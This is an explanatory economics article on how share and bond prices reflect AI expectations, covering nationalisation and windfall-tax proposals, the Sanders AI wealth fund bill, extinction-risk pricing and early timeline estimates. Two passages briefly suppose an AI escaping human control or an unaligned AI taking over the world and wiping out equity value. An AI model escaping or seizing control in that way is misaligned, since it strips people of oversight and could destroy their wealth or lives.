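A government that wants private investors to keep paying for data centres has a reason to compensate them if it expropriates their shares. If owners get back a fraction c of what their shares were worth, h(1 − c) replaces h in the formula.

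Caps and windfall commitments take effect only if a company does extremely well. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, though it dropped such caps in its 2025 restructuring. A cap can lower the price a lot even if investors think it will probably never apply, because much of a fast-growing company's value comes from its best possible outcomes. In the earlier example with an even chance of 3% or 5% growth, the AI firms were worth $21.3 trillion. If a commitment took a quarter of all payments in the 5% case, the firms would be worth $18.0 trillion, which is less than if growth were certain to be 4%.

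Price regulation leaves the shares with their owners but limits what the firms can charge. Shareholders lose and customers gain, as they do when competition gets stronger, so a fall in share prices would not mean that investors expected AI to be less useful.

Owners could also keep their shares on paper but lose control of the company. Managers might issue themselves large amounts of stock, or reserve the best models for a business of their own. An AI system that escaped human control could make ownership meaningless. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* mentions that misaligned AI could destroy equity value as one reason AI's effect on the equity premium is ambiguous. Unlike nationalisation, a takeover by AI might end the profits altogether, leaving no extra output to infer from them.

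### Proposals to tax or share AI profits

The most far-reaching recent proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the equity of large AI companies, payable in shares. According to a summary of the bill, the tax would also apply to new companies once their yearly AI sales reach $200 million. Thomson Reuters reports that the bill covers data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics. Companies with other lines of business would have to split them off, so that the public would own half of the AI business only.

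*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that the public's half would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out that the bill doesn't explain how the fund would pay 5% a year without selling shares. S&P 500 companies pay dividends of only about 1%.

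LPE Project describes the tax as payable in newly issued shares. To give the government half of the company, a firm with a billion shares would have to issue another billion. Each old share would then be worth half as much, and an event study would record an abnormal return of about −50%, even if the company's total value and investors' expectations for AI had not changed. The company's value would probably change too, because the government's shares would carry votes. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and a commission could use those votes to block profitable decisions.

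Roll Call (2026) considers the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. But even a 5% chance of losing half their shares should lower the AI firms' $20 trillion value by 2.5%, or $500 billion. That is more than the $440 billion of profit news from the invented release.

Smaller stakes have support in both parties and from some of the companies. Quartz (2026) traces the Trump administration's talks about stakes in AI firms to a pitch by Sam Altman in 2025. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), Trump said publicly in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that Altman wanted leading AI companies to give the government 5% of their equity.

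A 5% gift would cost the invented firms' owners $1 trillion. It would still be worth making if it removed a 15% chance of losing half their stake, an expected loss of $1.5 trillion. Sanders seems unlikely to accept that bargain. The Next Web (2026) reports that he dismissed an offer of 5% of profits as buying off the public, while David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's own plan "straight up confiscation of property". The government could instead buy shares at the market price, as LPE Project notes it has done with public money in more than twenty companies. The other owners would then lose nothing directly.

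Other proposals would tax profits or investment gains. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggests a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings (summarised by The Decoder). It also mentions "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" (quoted by Fortune, 2026), and describes these ideas as early and exploratory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains might have to fund a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*, 2026). South Korea's prime minister has also proposed linking a basic income to a tax on AI wealth, according to Windfall Trust.

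A House proposal that Fortune (2026) reported in September would put an excise tax on major AI companies and raise the rate automatically if unemployment climbed. For share prices, the automatic increase matters more than the starting rate, because the tax would be highest just when people who bought AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs needed the money. The revenue would also create jobs, which would reduce the need for insurance. Both effects should shrink the hedging premium in Chen's model.

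### How markets react to the threat of a tax

In August 2023 the Italian government unexpectedly announced a 40% windfall tax on banks' extra interest income. The banks lost about €9 billion in market value the next day, according to press reports, roughly three times what officials expected the tax to raise. The government then limited the tax, and the shares recovered some of their losses.

A one-time tax should lower market value by about what it costs. The larger fall suggests that investors also raised their estimate of h, because a government that has surprised banks once may do so again. Some of the extra fall could have come from uncertainty about how the tax would work.

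No comparable announcement has yet isolated the risk for AI firms. If the Sanders bill raised the probability of a 50% seizure by one percentage point, AI shares should have fallen by half a percent, well within their normal daily movement. The threat had also been building for weeks by then, so prices may already have reflected it. Kris Shen found that option prices implied higher expected returns for large companies that talk a lot about AI. That could be a sign of political risk, but it doesn't distinguish between taxes, seizure and ordinary regulation.

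### When money loses its value

The stochastic discount factor is zero after human extinction and close to zero under extreme abundance, so a share's payoffs in those futures add almost nothing to its price.

Suppose AI makes everyone ten times richer and multiplies AI firms' profits by 20. At γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth a hundredth of what it would have been worth without the boom, so the profits add only 20/100, or a fifth, as much to the price as they would in a world without AI progress. Now suppose investors give this future a 10% chance and otherwise expect nothing to change. The average expected payment almost triples, yet the price of a claim on it falls by 8%. Share prices would then say very little about the future in which AI had the greatest effect. (At γ = 0.5 the same future would raise the price, so the result depends on how fast the value of money falls.)

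Extinction and seizure enter the constant-growth formula in the same way, since either one ends the payments. But a higher chance of seizure lowers only the AI firms' share prices, while a higher chance of extinction lowers the price of every long-term asset. An analyst who takes r from bond yields has already included the risk of extinction, so adding it to h would count it twice.

Stock prices reflect the risk of a disaster more clearly when some investors and companies would survive it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite a study of the Cuban missile crisis which found that the stocks of companies headquartered in likely Soviet target cities did worse. Where a company had its headquarters would not have mattered in a war that killed everyone.

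### Removing the worthless states with a price ratio

Andrews and Farboodi use this principle to test whether bond yields fell around AI releases because investors saw a lower chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. Let M be the stochastic discount factor and Y an asset's payoff, and let q be the probability that M will be zero on the date of the payoff. Then

price = (1 − q) × E[M × Y, given that M is above zero].

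If two assets pay on the same date, the factor (1 − q) appears in both prices and cancels in their ratio. Suppose two bonds would cost $70 and $80 if money were certain to keep some value. At q = 10% they cost $63 and $72, and at q = 15% they cost $59.50 and $68. The ratio is 0.875 each time. A change in the ratio must therefore come from something other than q.

Andrews and Farboodi compare ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-protected ones that pay on the same date. The ordinary bonds rose relative to the protected ones around the 30 releases. The change is marginally significant for bonds that pay in nine years and more significant for bonds that pay later. They conclude that a change in q can't be the only reason yields fell, and suggest that investors may also have expected less inflation in the long run.

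The result does not rule out that q, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, fell as well. But to explain the whole decline in yields, q would have to have fallen by 2.93 percentage points over the 30 releases. Bond investors would then have to have put the yearly chance at 2.93% or more when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, or about one in four over ten years, which is hard to believe.

Another weakness of the ratio is that it can change when one kind of bond becomes easier to trade than the other. Andrews and Farboodi also measured it over the longer window of 30 trading days on each side, in which the yield results are weaker.

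Comparing AI shares with the whole market does not remove q in the same way, because shares pay out over many years. If AI firms have a duration of 25 and the market has a duration of 20, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of extinction lowers AI shares by 2.5% and the market by 2%. The half-point gap would look like bad news about AI profits. Dividend futures avoid this problem because their price is already a ratio, the value of a dividend divided by the value of a safe dollar on the same date. If fear of extinction lowered share prices, the price of dividend futures should not change.

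### Can anyone profit from being right?

Prices reflect a belief only if people trade on it, and critics of Chow and colleagues argue that no one has a reason to trade on a belief in extinction or unlimited abundance. Imagine a contract that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. If money is worthless by then, the contract is worth nothing to whoever holds it on the last day, so nobody would buy it the day before, or any earlier in the hope of reselling it. An investor who correctly foresees either outcome can spend a little more and take longer holidays, but that is too little to affect world interest rates. On this view, rates would change only when huge numbers of ordinary savers expected the same.

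Chow and colleagues reply that people can gain by borrowing. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year and can borrow $10 at no interest. On average they will repay only $5, because half the time there will be no one to repay. They benefit by spending the money now, whether or not other investors ever agree with them.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way when their own lives are at risk. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies of the Cold War found that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. Still, most people can't borrow large sums without collateral, and those who can must be able to repay if the world doesn't end. The reply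 shows that a correct belief has some value to its holder, but not that a few believers could move the price.

Investors can also bet that interest rates will rise before payoffs become worthless. Chow and colleagues estimate that a fund of long-term bonds with a duration of 20 would lose 60% if rates rose by three percentage points. The loss would be closer to 45%, because the duration rule overstates the effect of such a large rise, but betting against the fund would still earn a great deal. The bet pays only if other investors change their minds in time, and Chow and colleagues concede that those investors might not if an unaligned AI took over the world overnight.

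The same is true of shares. If everyone knew that the AI firms' shares would become worthless in ten years, investors would value only the next ten years of payments, and the firms would be worth $6.3 trillion instead of $20 trillion. If only one investor knew, they could profit by betting against the shares, provided that others found out while the money was still useful. An investor who expected a long boom first would do better to buy the shares and sell them during the boom. Early investors in Nvidia have already made a lot of money from AI's progress, and they can spend it regardless of what happens later. Share prices should therefore contain more information about the next few years of AI than about its long-run outcome.

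### An early attempt to read AI timelines from share prices

In *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?*, written some years ago, Tobias Baumann asked whether investors believed there was a 10% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. He argued that a company that built such an AI and captured only 5% of world output, then about $78 trillion a year, would be far more valuable than any existing company. If investors believed this, shares in leading AI developers should already have been rising much faster than others.

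Alphabet's shares had roughly doubled since it bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in early 2014, but so had the Nasdaq-100 index of mostly technology companies. Around the time DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Alphabet rose by about 4% and the Nasdaq by 2%. Baumann concluded that investors confidently rejected the 10% estimate, and that their rejection was evidence against it.

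The argument can be checked with the valuation formulas. A profit of $3.9 trillion a year (5% of $78 trillion) that starts in ten years and grows by 4% a year is worth about $45 trillion today at a discount rate of 8%. A 10% chance of that profit is worth about $4.5 trillion. If five companies were equally likely to win it, Alphabet's chance would be worth about $900 billion, far more than the roughly $500 billion the whole company was worth in 2016.

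Baumann considered the objection that a government or regulators might take the profits, and replied that this risk would lower their expected value somewhat but not by orders of magnitude. The formula supports his reply, since a 2% yearly chance of total loss, starting today, lowers the $900 billion to about $490 billion.

A lower value of money weakens the argument more. If superintelligence made everyone ten times richer, 5% of world output would be ten times larger, but at γ = 2 each dollar would be worth a hundredth as much. Alphabet's part would fall from $900 billion to $90 billion, or about $49 billion with the risk of seizure. A commenter on the post similarly argued that after a very fast takeoff, people might be equally well or badly off whether or not they owned Alphabet shares. Baumann answered that the consequences would be so large that prices should still react strongly if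 investors believed in them. But a reaction in bonds or in the whole market would not show up as a gain for Alphabet relative to the Nasdaq.

The AlphaGo test is even less conclusive. Two percentage points of extra return added about $10 billion to Alphabet's value. On the assumptions that give $900 billion, the match would explain that gain if it raised the chance of superintelligence by only 0.1 percentage points, but random movements in Alphabet's shares could explain it just as well.

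AI shares have since risen far more than the rest of the market. World output is now about $126 trillion, so the same 5% share would be worth $73 trillion today if superintelligence were certain to arrive in ten years. The $27 trillion that AI-related companies gained between November 2022 and July 2026 would correspond to a 37% chance of that. But the gain could instead reflect expectations of decades of good profits from chips, cloud computing and chatbots, without superintelligence.
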